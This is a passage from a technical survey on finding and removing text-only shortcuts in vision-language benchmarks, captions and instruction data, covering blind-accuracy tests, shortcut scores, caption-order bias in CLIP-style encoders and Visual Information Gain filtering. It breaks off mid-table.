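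Training on the text raised blind accuracy by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, 13.1 on CV-Bench and 4.1 on VideoMME, but lowered it by 0.7 on MMMU. The first version of the paper reported larger gains of 31.4, 33.3, 6.4 and 8.6 points, in the same order. The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are filled-in templates, while people and language models wrote those in the other two, so templates again appear to be the main source of learnable patterns.

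MMMU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and a language model can answer many of them from general knowledge, which it has before any training on the test set. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 42.8% without the images and 49.4% with them. The gain from training on the test set measures patterns specific to the dataset, so it doesn't show whether the questions need their images. Blind accuracy includes general knowledge as well, so a developer needs both figures.

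#### Finding the pattern with a random forest

The fine-tuned language model can detect a shortcut without revealing what it is. Brown and colleagues therefore also use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are hand-designed features, such as the question's length, the objects the question mentions and how often each object was the right answer in the training parts. The forest runs on an ordinary processor and shows how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

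On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the random forest scored 61.4% on a measure that gives partial credit for close estimates, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that used only answer frequencies. The average size for the object's type had a feature importance of 0.968 out of 1. Dishwashers in the test averaged 90.4 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3.4, so their size is much easier to guess than that of ceiling lights, which averaged 71.8 centimetres with a standard deviation of 55.8. The suggested remedy is to drop the types that hardly vary in size, or to choose examples whose sizes differ more.

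The features can leak the answer. Some features that Brown and colleagues designed for CV-Bench measured how common the held-out question's correct answer was. Their reported scores exclude these features because computing them requires knowing the answer. The method also works poorly on questions without templates, where a program can't easily extract features.

#### Removing the questions with the highest scores

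Once every question has a score, Brown and colleagues' Iterative Bias Pruning removes a small batch of questions with the highest s(x), retrains the diagnostic model on the rest, and recalculates the scores. It repeats these steps until it has removed a set number of questions or no score exceeds a chosen limit. Recalculating matters because each deletion changes the answer frequencies. If "2" is the most common answer to counting questions and the procedure deletes enough questions with that answer, "3" may become the best guess.

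In practice, the automatic procedure was less effective than hand-written filters, which Brown and colleagues used to make VSI-Bench-Debiased. This version keeps 2,362 of the original 5,130 questions. The table compares methods by the vision-blind gap, which is accuracy with the video minus accuracy without it. All figures in the table are for the video model that Brown and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 template questions.

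| How questions were removed | Share removed | Vision-blind gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 12.4 |
| At random | 54% | 12.4 |
| Automatically, ranked within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Automatically, evenly across question types | 54% | 14.1 |
| Automatically, in the same numbers per type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| With hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

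The third row shows that s(x) can mislead as a measure of success. The average score fell steadily as the procedure removed questions, but the gap between seeing and blind accuracy showed no clear change. On MMMU, removing the 100 highest-ranked of 900 questions widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range that random removal produced.

The hand-written filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Randomly removing the same number of questions of each type left the gap at 12.4 points, so the changed mix doesn't explain the wider gap.

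The two diagnostic models selected mostly different questions for removal. Of the 1,132 questions selected by at least one model, only 68 were selected by both, although the lists differed in length and in how they ranked questions. Even replacing one language model with another changed about 40% of the top thousand questions. Scores of this kind are more useful for finding types of question that have a problem than for assessing a single question.

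### Including what the image adds

A question can be partly guessable and still benefit from the image. Korkut and colleagues use two measures to separate these properties. The Blind Gap is blind accuracy minus chance, and the Visual Gain is accuracy with the video minus blind accuracy, so it is the same as the vision-blind gap. These are their averages over four vision-language models, in points:

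| Test | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 4.7 | 3.1 |

MM-AU and VRU-Accident both have large Blind Gaps, but the video helps models a great deal on VRU-Accident and hurts them on MM-AU, where all four did better without it. Korkut and colleagues checked whether the models had seen too few frames, and found that one model's accuracy fell further as they raised the number from 8 to 64 and then 256.

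They also define a Shortcut Score for each question, which combines two parts. The first part, T, covers how confidently text-only models get the question right:

T = average over text-only models of c × (1 − H / ln K)

Here c is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, K is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, measured with natural logarithms. The second part, V, covers how much the video raises the probability of the right answer:

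V = average over vision-language models of [p(right answer with video) − p(right answer without video)] / (1 − 1/K)

The Shortcut Score is S = T − V, and Korkut and colleagues keep questions with S of at most 0.1.

If each text-only model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.85 and splits the rest equally among the other options, T is about 0.58. If the video raises the vision-language models' probability from 0.85 to 0.95, V is about 0.13 and S is 0.45, so the filter removes the question. On another question, the models give the right answer a probability of only 0.30 without the video, which is little better than chance, and 0.90 with it. T is then close to zero, V is 0.80 and S is about −0.80. The filter keeps this question, whereas a rule that deletes every question a model answers correctly without the video would remove it after a lucky guess.

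The filter kept 836 of MM-AU's 2,453 questions. For LLaVA-OneVision, which was not used in the filtering, the Blind Gap fell from 25.7 to 10.4 points and the Visual Gain rose from −0.2 to 7.4. On VRU-Accident, the filter kept 4,088 of 6,000 questions, and the Visual Gain rose from 12.9 to 25.5 points.

Korkut and colleagues conclude that their Shortcut Score works better than B-Clean, a simpler filter that deletes every question a model answers correctly without visual input. But their figures for B-Clean are inconsistent, so the comparison doesn't show which filter to use. On MM-AU, where chance is 20%, they report a Blind Gap of −5.0 for B-Clean, which implies a blind accuracy of 15.0%. Accuracy with the video was 23.5%, so the Visual Gain should be +8.5 points, but the published value is −19.9. For VRU-Accident, the same calculation gives +30.6 instead of −10.7. If the accuracies and Blind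 Gaps are correct, B-Clean did better than the Shortcut Score on both measures, although it kept fewer questions.

### Which cues matter

DriveBench questions can contain cues to their own answers, because many identify an object by the camera that recorded it and its coordinates in the image. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a model given no image inferred from the coordinates (480, 520) that an object was near the centre, so it was probably a vehicle on the road and probably going ahead.

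They gave several ready-made models black images and compared the results with accuracy on clear images. On three-option questions about how objects are moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the clear images and 59.5% with the black ones, and Phi-3.5 went from 56.5% to 58.5%. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, below the 33% expected from guessing, perhaps because it declined to answer some questions about a black image. Testing only Qwen2-VL-72B would have suggested that the questions are sound, which is why step 2 requires several models.

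The re-sampling may also have left some imbalance in these questions. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" in every corrupted setting, whatever the picture showed, and its 13-billion-parameter version scored 50.0% with and without the images. That suggests "going ahead" is still the right answer to about half of the questions.

The problem also affects free-form answers. GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open questions about prediction and planning without images, when another language model graded its answers. General advice, such as keeping a safe distance, can sound right in almost any traffic scene.

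The best evidence on individual cues comes from medical questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They looked for three features in the options that could reveal the answer:

- The right option is the only one that is noticeably longer or more specific.
- A distractor contains an absolute word such as "always", "never" or "only", which makes it implausible.
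- The right option is the only one that specifies something like a location, direction or range.

They had GPT-5.4 make small edits that removed the cue without changing the image, the question or the right answer. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each original and edited question. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on the 306 questions with a length cue, 3.5 points on the 101 with absolute wording and 4.8 points on the 101 with a spatial cue.

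An edit can also make a question harder for unrelated reasons, so Wang and colleagues checked which answers the models switched to. In the length group, models chose the lengthened distractor 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often. This could mean that the models used length as a cue or, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that the edit made the distractor more medically plausible. Experts judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid.

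These cues explain only part of models' accuracy without the image. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the image, question and options, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the options. Adding the question to the options raised accuracy by about 24 points, and adding the image raised it by another 9. Some of the information in the question is legitimate, because a patient's history helps narrow down a diagnosis. To bring accuracy without the image down to chance in a field like medicine, a developer would have to delete realistic questions.

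Wang and colleagues also filtered and repaired questions from three of the sets to make a subset of 1,000, on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so the text must often suggest a wrong answer. As with VQA-CP, a method could score well by avoiding the answers that the text suggests. Models scored 28.5% on this subset when given only the image and options, and 26.6% when also given the question.

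Selecting questions that models get wrong can also select faulty questions. Wang and colleagues classified 70 errors on the subset and traced 29 to problems with the question or its data, more than to any other cause. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to have a person check the questions that remain after filtering, especially in synthetic data, where the answer key may also come from a model.

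A test without images can't detect cues inside the images. Wang and colleagues counted 4,970 visible marks or overlays, such as arrows and circles, in a collection of 13,940 images. When they erased such marks from 200 images, three of their models lost 3.2 to 3.8 points of accuracy. Other models' output often mentioned the marks, but their accuracy fell little when the marks were erased.

### Applying the check to training data

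Brown and colleagues built the Test-set Stress-Test for benchmarks and didn't test it on training data. Their experiment with 10,000 template questions shows why that is worth trying. Training on those questions improved a model's score almost as much without the video as with it. Before that training, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 36.7% on VSI-Bench with the video and 25.9% without it. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.0%, so testing the off-the-shelf model without video gave no sign of a problem. After training, the scores were 57.1% and 44.7%, and the gap between them was only 1.6 points wider.

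On VSI-Bench-Debiased, the same training raised accuracy by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 points without it. The model had probably learned something about using the video from the training questions, though little of this showed on the original test. A training set with shortcuts can still be useful, and deleting all the affected items might remove some of that benefit.

Training sets are usually too large for five rounds of fine-tuning on every item, so a developer can train a text-only model on a random sample and use it to score another sample from each source or template. All questions about the same image should go in the same sample, or the model may recognise the scene from its text.

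Deleting high-scoring items is a cruder repair than changing the process that generated them, because a shortcut usually comes from a pattern across many questions. For example, "two" is a good answer to a counting question and becomes a cue only when too many counting questions share it. If some answers are too common, the generator can produce more questions with the rare ones. If the style of the distractors gives away the answer, the developer can borrow distractors from other items, as Kulgod and colleagues did. A high-scoring item may also still be useful for training, depending on how much the image further lowers the loss.

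After each repair, the developer should train a new text-only model rather than retest the old one. The old model learned the previous cue, so its accuracy can fall to chance even when the repaired data contain a different cue that a new model would learn.

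## Checking captions for a fixed layout

Captions have no answer key, so blind accuracy can't reveal their shortcuts. They can instead be checked for a fixed layout, in which every caption gives the same kind of information in the same place. An image-text encoder trained on such captions can learn to use that part of the caption and neglect the rest. Counting words catches some fixed layouts but can miss a common and harmful one, in which the first sentence summarises the whole image.

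### What to measure

Opening phrases are the easiest to check. Some come from the prompt. For example, the instructions in *Synth²* (2024) required every caption to begin with "This is an image of". *Aesthetic Image Captioning From Weakly-Labelled Photographs* (2019) counts the different words and word sequences at each position from the start of the caption. If a sample has three different first words but hundreds of different tenth words, its captions share an opening. This count only detects repeated wording, though. "A cat sleeps on a chair" and "Two boats enter the harbour" have no words in common, but both summarise a scene, and a dataset could open every caption with such a summary without looking repetitive.

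The distribution of caption lengths matters more than the average, because a narrow distribution leaves a model unprepared for shorter or longer text. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) found that InternVL2 reliably wrote captions of the length they requested, while two LLaVA-Next models struggled to write long ones consistently. A caption's length doesn't show which part of it holds the useful information.

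The usual measure of repeated word sequences is the type-token ratio, the number of different sequences divided by the total number. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) reports ratios for synthetic captions of time series, which rise from 0.029 for single words to 0.605 for sequences of five. Captions that people had rewritten had higher ratios at every length. *CaTS-Bench* concludes that the synthetic captions are far from rigidly templated, but the ratio can't establish that. Changing one word creates a new five-word sequence, so captions that put different names and numbers into one template can still have a high ratio. The ratio also tends to fall as a dataset grows, so a fair comparison needs equal amounts of text. *Describing like humans* (2019) notes that the same sequence can appear in sentences with different meanings.

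Vocabulary size can also mislead. MS-COCO's captions contain 20,155 different nouns, but according to *What's in a Caption?* (2022), 723 of them account for 90% of all noun uses. Comparing how often each word occurs in synthetic and human captions is more informative. *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) did this for a captioning model trained on a language model's text, and found that the model overused words such as "pictured" and "cityscape". These words lowered its score against human captions even when they were correct. *Speaking the Same Language* (2017) had already found differences in word frequencies and vocabulary size between machine and human captions, before large language models were used to write captions. None of these counts measures word order.

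A classifier's accuracy can summarize many such differences in one number. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 30,000 captions from each of three commercial models, all describing the same 10,000 images. A small language model trained to identify which model wrote each caption was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for people who had studied 50 examples.

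That accuracy barely depended on layout. The classifier still scored 99.4% after Tao and colleagues shuffled the words, at least 95.6% after another model paraphrased the captions, and 92.9% when it had only keywords. It relied mostly on which words the captions used and what they mentioned. Near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that generators leave recognisable patterns in their captions, but not that a model trained on those captions will use the patterns as a shortcut.

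Tao and colleagues compared captioning models with one another. To compare synthetic captions with human ones, a developer should use captions of the same images, or the classifier may separate them by subject matter. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes two useful classifiers for comparing sets of text. One uses only word frequencies, and the other is a small transformer that can also detect differences in grammar and style. If both separate the captions almost perfectly, comparing them gives no information about order.

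Such a classifier can also filter a dataset. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (2023) keeps an altered caption only if its classifier gives the caption more than a 30% chance of being authentic. If synthetic captions are as easy to recognise as those in Tao and colleagues' experiment, a filter like this would delete nearly all of them.

Sentence order needs a separate measure. One option is to label each sentence by its function, such as naming the main subject or describing the background, and count how often each label appears in each position. Another is to score each sentence against the image with a pretrained encoder and average the scores by position. If the first sentence scores much higher than the others, this suggests that captions open with a summary. However, the encoder may be biased towards summaries, so this score can exaggerate how much of the information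 they contain.

### What happens when the summary moves

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) found summaries at the start of long captions, whether written by people or models. In ShareGPT4V, a training set with model-written captions for 1.2 million images, one caption begins "This image captures a serene moment at a zoo, featuring three majestic giraffes". DOCCI, a test set of detailed human descriptions, has the same layout. One of its captions starts with a high-angle view of a faded street corner and then describes a word painted in orange.

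They mainly studied Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer text. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, or about three or four sentences. Long-CLIP extends this to 248 by stretching the position embeddings, the numbers that mark each token's position in the text. Its developers then fine-tuned it on ShareGPT4V, matching each image both to the full caption and to the first sentence alone.

Lavoie and colleagues gave Long-CLIP each DOCCI caption and measured how often it ranked the right image first. Swapping the caption's first and fourth sentences lowered this accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points.

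Swapping sentences gives better evidence of a shortcut than deleting the summary because it leaves all the information in the caption. Deleting the summary removes facts that may appear nowhere else, so even an encoder that used every sentence equally well would lose some accuracy. Swapping can still make the text harder to follow, for example by putting "it" before the object it refers to.

Adding details to the summary also slightly lowered Long-CLIP's average similarity between matching images and captions, from 0.320 with the summary alone to 0.308 with the full caption.

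#### The bias in the original encoders

Part of this bias predates training on long captions. Lavoie and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP and two of SigLIP, a similar encoder with a different contrastive loss. All four had trained mostly on single-sentence captions. To stay within the models' input limits, the researchers used only the first two sentences of each DOCCI caption, about 47 tokens on average.

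In the padding test, Lavoie and colleagues put one to five copies of "This is a photo." before the caption. This added no information but pushed the useful words further back. Accuracy fell for all four encoders, and it fell sharply for both SigLIP models after one or two copies.

The other test swapped the two sentences. All four encoders did worse on DOCCI, and SigLIP2 dropped the most, by 8.5 points. For the SigLIP models, putting the summary second cancelled the benefit of having a second sentence. The effect varies by dataset. On Urban1k, a set of city scenes with long captions, the same swap changed the original CLIP's accuracy by only +0.1 points when searching for images and −1.3 points when searching for captions.

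Long-CLIP therefore started from an encoder that already relied mostly on early tokens, and its training captions began with a summary. Contrastive training put little pressure on the encoder to use later tokens, since telling apart the 1,024 captions in a batch takes only 10 bits of information.

Changing the encoder's design didn't solve the problem. TULIP, which encodes the relative positions of tokens, still lost 7.3 points on DOCCI when the first and fourth sentences were swapped, compared with 8.7 for the Long-CLIP model of the same size. Lavoie and colleagues also trained a Long-CLIP that averaged its output over all tokens. It lost 11.0 points, compared with 10.4 for the ordinary version.

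### Training without the summary

Their remedy, DeBias-CLIP, changes the captions instead. It keeps the full caption as one training text and replaces the other, which in Long-CLIP was the summary alone. Take this caption as an example:

"A woman sells fruit at a street market. She wears a green apron. Three crates of oranges stand in front of her. A white van stands behind the stall."

The method makes the second training text in three steps:

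1. Drop the summary, which leaves the apron, the oranges and the van.
2. Choose at random how many of these sentences to use, then draw that many in random order. If the number is two, the result might be "A white van stands behind the stall. She wears a green apron."
3. Pad the start. This text takes up about 16 of the encoder's 248 positions, so about 232 empty ones follow it. Move a random number of them to the front, just after the marker that opens the text.

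The image now has to match a text about a van and an apron, which may begin at the 10th position or the 200th. The example is also flawed because "she" no longer refers to anyone. Lavoie and colleagues treat sentences as independent, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

Training adds the losses for the two texts:

L = λ L_sampled + (1 − λ) L_full

where λ is the weight of the sampled text. A small weight is enough. Accuracy on short captions peaked at λ = 0.1 and on long ones at 0.25, and higher values made both worse.

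The table shows how often each version ranked the right image first, in per cent. MS-COCO and Flickr30k have short captions, while Urban1k and DOCCI have long ones. Each of the last three rows adds one step to the row above it.

| Training | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP, one epoch | 40.4 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| Long-CLIP, three epochs | 40.6 | 33.9 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
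| Drop the summary | 42.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| Sample the other sentences | 41.9 | 35.8 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| Pad the start | 43.0 | 36.6 | 93.0 | 79.7 |

The second row is the fair baseline because the three versions below it also trained for three epochs. Dropping the summary accounts for nearly all the improvement on long captions, with gains of 9.9 points on Urban1k and 5.7 on DOCCI. The other two steps together add just under a point on each short-caption set but lower the DOCCI score by 1.2 points. A developer who cares only about long captions could stop after the first step.

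Removing the summary sentence also helped SmartCLIP, a different method that trains on a random number of sentences from each caption, always starting with the summary. When Lavoie and colleagues trained it on the full caption without the first sentence, its accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.5% on Urban1k and from 78.0% to 81.8% on DOCCI, but fell slightly on MS-COCO, from 42.4% to 42.2%. Similar gains from two training methods make it more likely that the summary had been lowering accuracy.

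DeBias-CLIP reduced the dependence on sentence order but didn't remove it. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered performance on DOCCI by 3.5 points instead of 9.7. Versions built on SigLIP and SigLIP2 still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points, so some of the bias from their original training remained.

With a larger version of the encoder, DeBias-CLIP lost 2.0 points when the summary was moved and 12.1 when it was deleted, while Long-CLIP lost 8.7 and 18.3. Because DeBias-CLIP depends so little on the summary's position, much of the drop in the deletion test is probably due to missing information.

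Captions in DOCCI and Urban1k also open with summaries, so relying on that layout can raise an encoder's standard scores. Moving a sentence in the captions lowered Long-CLIP's DOCCI score by nearly ten points, a drop that could not be predicted from its standard score.

### Long training captions and short prompts

Text-to-image models have a different problem with layout, because their developers often train them on long, detailed captions while many users type only a few words. Brack and colleagues studied this by training Stable Diffusion 1.1, an early open image generator, for four more epochs on a million images. Every run used the same images in the same order, with different captions.

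*How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* used InternVL2 to write captions with a limit of 5, 20, 40 or 60 words. In another version, each image had a caption of random length, and a further run used the original alt-text. The captioning prompt, which is in the supplement, also prohibited starting a caption with "The image".

To test the models, Brack and colleagues took over a thousand short prompts and had GPT-4o write three increasingly detailed versions of each. Each model generated ten images per prompt. The researchers used automatic measures to score how well each image matched its prompt (alignment), how attractive it looked, and how much the images for the same prompt differed.

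Training on the longest captions gave better alignment than training on alt-text at every prompt length. But with minimal prompts, the long-caption model's images were often bland, with grey backgrounds and little variety. For "fog rolling into New York City", the model trained on alt-text produced a wider range of scenes. Brack and colleagues explain that a model trained on complete descriptions defaults to the most generic option for anything the prompt leaves out. Alt-text also gave the most attractive images overall, even though it was the noisiest text.

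Training on captions of random length largely avoided this trade-off. It gave the best alignment scores on Brack and colleagues' own prompts, closed much of the gap in attractiveness and reduced the loss of variety. On GenAI-Bench, a separate test of alignment, random lengths scored 0.650, slightly below the 60-word captions (0.658) but well above the alt-text (0.602). The evidence that random lengths improve alignment is mixed, but any loss was small. Brack and colleagues recommend lengths of 5 to 50 words on the project page of *How to Train your Text‑to‑Image Model*.

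Other kinds of variety helped less. Brack and colleagues also had InternVL2 write captions as 20 different personas, including a poet, a mechanic and a detective. The style varied widely, but alignment fell to 0.631 on GenAI-Bench. Random length may have worked better because it matches a real difference between training captions and prompts, whereas few users write prompts in the styles of these personas.

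Brack and colleagues also found no clear benefit from giving an image a new caption in each epoch, even when they trained on only about 66,000 images for 15 epochs. But *i1* (2026) found that five captions per image improved results for a model trained on ImageNet images, especially when there were few images. Brack and colleagues started from a generator that had already been trained on many captions, which may explain the difference.

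#### Gender in captions and images

The captions also affected the gender of the people in generated images. Brack and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations and used a classifier to estimate the share of men. Models trained on the longest captions and on random-length captions produced similar shares, both close to the share in the training images. Varying the length had little effect, as expected, since the two sets of captions mentioned men and women at similar rates.

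The model trained on the original alt-text, which mentioned men less often, shifted less towards men than the other two models, but it still generated more men than the starting model did. The wording of the captions therefore only partly determines the result. Men made up less than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions, but about 80% of those in the generated images. Brack and colleagues suggest that the dataset had too few psychologists to change what the model had already learned.

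The study used one fairly small generator and relied on automatic measures, which are an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Its prompts are still a good way to test for this shift, because each set describes the same subject at four lengths.

### Telling a harmful layout from a harmless one

A fixed layout can help image generators follow prompts. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, recaptioned 19 million images with a four-part template: subject, setting, aesthetics and camera. They fine-tuned two image generators on these captions and on copies with the parts in random order. A visual question-answering model estimated how likely each generated image was to show what its caption described. With one generator, the fixed order scored 0.863 and the random order 0.856.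 With the other, the scores were 0.828 and 0.812. In shorter runs, the difference was at most 0.003.

Merchant and colleagues argue that a template saves the model from having to learn that order doesn't matter. This is useful if users write their prompts in the same order as the template, but the experiment didn't test free-form prompts. The result is compatible with that of Lavoie and colleagues, because a layout does harm only when the model depends on it and the text the model receives in use doesn't follow it.

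The direct test is to change the layout of the test texts, keep their content, and see whether the score moves. For an image-text encoder, a developer can compare accuracy on the original captions with accuracy after each of these changes:

- Swap the first sentence with a later one.
- Swap two later sentences, as a control. If this costs as much, the encoder is sensitive to any disruption of the text, and the position of the summary isn't the specific problem.
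- Add a neutral sentence at the start. If accuracy falls, the encoder depends on finding useful words early.

If every training caption begins with the same phrase, the developer should also test with and without that phrase, because removing it moves all the useful words to earlier positions.

For an image generator, the equivalent check is to write the same prompt at several lengths and compare the images' alignment with the prompt and their variety. Measuring alignment alone would not have revealed the bland images in Brack and colleagues' experiment.

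Running the same tests on the model before fine-tuning helps separate bias that the new captions introduced from bias that was already there. The test texts should also come from more than one source. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), replacing alt-text with synthetic captions made an image generator do worse on prompts from Conceptual Captions, a set of web captions, but not on human-written captions from MS-COCO. The captioning model had learned from human-written captions, so testing only on MS-COCO would have missed the shift.

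## Filtering instruction data by how much the image matters

Text-only audits work best on questions with short answers or a list of options. But much instruction data has long, free-form answers in which only some words depend on the image. A filter for such data can compare a model's loss on the answer with and without the image, then keep the examples, or even the individual words, for which the image lowers the loss. The Shortcut Score for traffic videos included a similar comparison, but only for multiple-choice questions.

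### Visual Information Gain

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, call this difference Visual Information Gain (VIG). For a question Q, an image I and an answer A made up of T tokens, it is

VIG = L(A | Q) − L(A | Q, I)

where L is the model's average loss per answer token. Written out by token, this is

VIG = (1/T) Σ_t [log p(a_t | Q, I, earlier answer tokens) − log p(a_t | Q, earlier answer tokens)]

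with natural logarithms. The score is positive if the image makes the answer easier to predict and negative if it makes the answer harder to predict.

Suppose a photograph shows a black cat on a red sofa, and the training example asks "What is on the sofa?" with the answer "A black cat". A model might give these probabilities:

| Word | Without the image | With the image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
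| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| black | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.79 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.10 |

The VIG is the average gain per word, 2.89 / 3 = 0.96. If the answer were "In this picture there is a black cat" and the image didn't help with the five extra words, the score would drop to 2.89 / 8 = 0.36. The image matters just as much to both answers, so a ranking by VIG partly depends on how wordy the generator's answers are.

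Lee and Hwang computed the scores with models that had finished only the first stage of training, image captioning. They heavily blurred each image to imitate a missing one. On LLaVA's instruction data, words such as "black", "lying" and "flying" gained between 5 and 7, while "a", "of" and "the" gained almost nothing.

### Selecting examples, then words

The main experiment used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. Its instruction data contain about 625,000 examples with images and 40,000 without. Lee and Hwang kept all the text-only examples and the 70% of examples with images that had the highest VIG. In a further run, they also masked low-scoring tokens from the loss, so the model still read those tokens as context but wasn't trained to produce them.

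The table compares these runs with training on all the data and on a random 70% of it. LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet have open-ended questions, and MMBench has multiple-choice questions. The last two columns give the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image (CHAIR) and the percentage of answers with a hallucination (MMHal), so lower is better.

| Training data | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | MMBench | CHAIR | MMHal |
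|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0 | 28.6 | 65.5 | 52.9 | 71.3 |
| Random 70% | 58.5 | 27.3 | 56.0 | 53.1 | 71.3 |
| Top 70% by VIG | 58.7 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 | 63.5 |
| Top 70%, low-scoring tokens masked | 61.2 | 32.7 | 66.3 | 47.0 | 62.8 |

Selecting examples by VIG beat random selection on all five measures. Lee and Hwang write that on the four benchmarks in their shorter comparison, it also beat training on all the data, but their figures show it scoring lower on LLaVA-Bench and MMBench. They give somewhat different numbers for the same runs in two places, so small differences in this table mean little. MMHal has only 96 questions, so the drop from 71.3% to 62.8% is about eight questions.

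Only the run with masking beat the full dataset on every measure. Lee and Hwang didn't try masking on the full dataset, so their results don't show whether discarding 30% of the data helped.

Masking removed only tokens that the image made harder to predict, which is not what the method's description suggests. These were about a quarter of the tokens in the selected examples. The method uses the same threshold for tokens as for examples, which was −0.021 for this model. Filler words like "a" and "of", with gains just above zero, therefore stayed in the loss. Some of the masked tokens were probably false claims about the image, which could explain why the model hallucinated less. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the threshold was 0.046, high enough to remove most filler, and only 21% of the original answer tokens remained in the loss.

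Selection with masking also improved every reported benchmark score for the larger LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V 7B and Open-Qwen2VL 2B. Consistent gains across four models are better evidence for the method than any single gain.

#### Attention and text-only ability

After VIG training, LLaVA-1.5 7B gave a larger share of its attention to image tokens in every layer, especially the middle ones. Attention to a token doesn't show that the model uses it, so another of Lee and Hwang's tests is more informative. They gave models an image with a misleading description and asked a question about the image. Accuracy rose from 32.1% with ordinary training to 42.3% with VIG training, while accuracy without the misleading text barely changed (77.9% and 78.2%).

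Text-only ability hardly changed either. The 7B model went from 51.7% to 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 15.3% to 15.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The published 13B figures are all identical to these, presumably because of a copying error. ShareGPT4V's scores also stayed about the same or rose slightly. Keeping all 40,000 text-only examples may have helped preserve these abilities.

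### What a low or high score can mean

A low VIG doesn't prove that a question can be answered without the image. The wording of POPE's balanced yes-or-no questions offers few clues to the answer, yet their VIG scores cluster around zero. Lee and Hwang interpret this as a balance between visual and textual cues. It seems more likely that the scoring model, which had only learned to write captions, couldn't yet use the image to answer these questions.

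The filter may therefore discard questions because they are hard for the scoring model. It kept 98.4% of the examples from OCR-VQA and 92.6% of those from TextVQA, both of which involve reading text in images, but only 44.2% of those from GQA, whose questions often concern objects and their relations. Some GQA answers are easy to guess, but the retention rate doesn't show how many examples were discarded for that reason and how many because they were too difficult. The filter kept examples with rare objects at least as often as those with common ones, retaining 66.1% of the rarest group and 63.0% of the most common.

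High scores can also mislead, because ranking by VIG can favour arbitrary details over knowledge. A serial number on a label is nearly impossible to predict from the question, so an answer that copies it from the image can score very high, while a useful explanation of what the label means may score close to zero.

A false answer can also score well. Lee and Hwang kept the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl" fixed and changed the image. The score was 0.923 with a matching image, 0.409 with a cat of another colour and −0.520 with a dog. The answer would have passed the threshold of −0.021 even with the cat of another colour, because the image still supported much of the sentence. Masking might remove the word "white", but only if the scoring model detects that the cat is another colour.

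### Filters that check whether the text is true

Older filters ask whether a text matches its image. BLIP (2022) is an early example, with a step that writes captions for web images and filters out poor matches. Image-text encoders can do similar filtering by giving each pair a similarity score. Truth and need are separate properties, as these examples for the photograph of the black cat show:

| Question | Answer | Is it true? | Does it need the image? |
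|---|---|---|---|
| What do cats mostly eat? | Meat | Yes | No |
| What colour is the sofa? | Red | Yes | Yes |
| What is on the sofa? | A white cat | Partly | Yes |

A filter that checks whether answers are true should accept those about food and the sofa's colour. Filtering by whether a question requires the image should remove the question about food, but it may keep the white cat example.

Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evian*, check truth in more detail than a similarity score can. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, first separates an answer into visual descriptions, inferences and claims that rely on outside knowledge. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then gives three scores from 1 to 5:

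- Image-text consistency: whether the image supports the visual description.
- Logical coherence: whether the inferences follow from what the image shows.
- Factual accuracy: whether the outside knowledge is correct.

The overall score is the average of the three scores. An answer with no inference gets 2 for logic, and one with no outside knowledge gets 2 for facts, so "A black cat is on the sofa" can score at most (5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3. Adding "Cats are mammals" raises the factual score to 5 and the average to 4, even though that fact can be known without the image. VIG would probably fall, because the added words benefit little from the image. The two filters can therefore rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

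To test Evian, Jia and colleagues built a pool of 300,000 examples and had a language model insert errors into 250,000 of them. Each filter chose 10,000 examples, on which they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B. These are the average scores over six benchmarks:

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.2 |
| CLIP similarity | 65.3 |
| BLIP similarity | 65.7 |
| BLIP-2 similarity | 68.1 |
| One overall score from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.3 |
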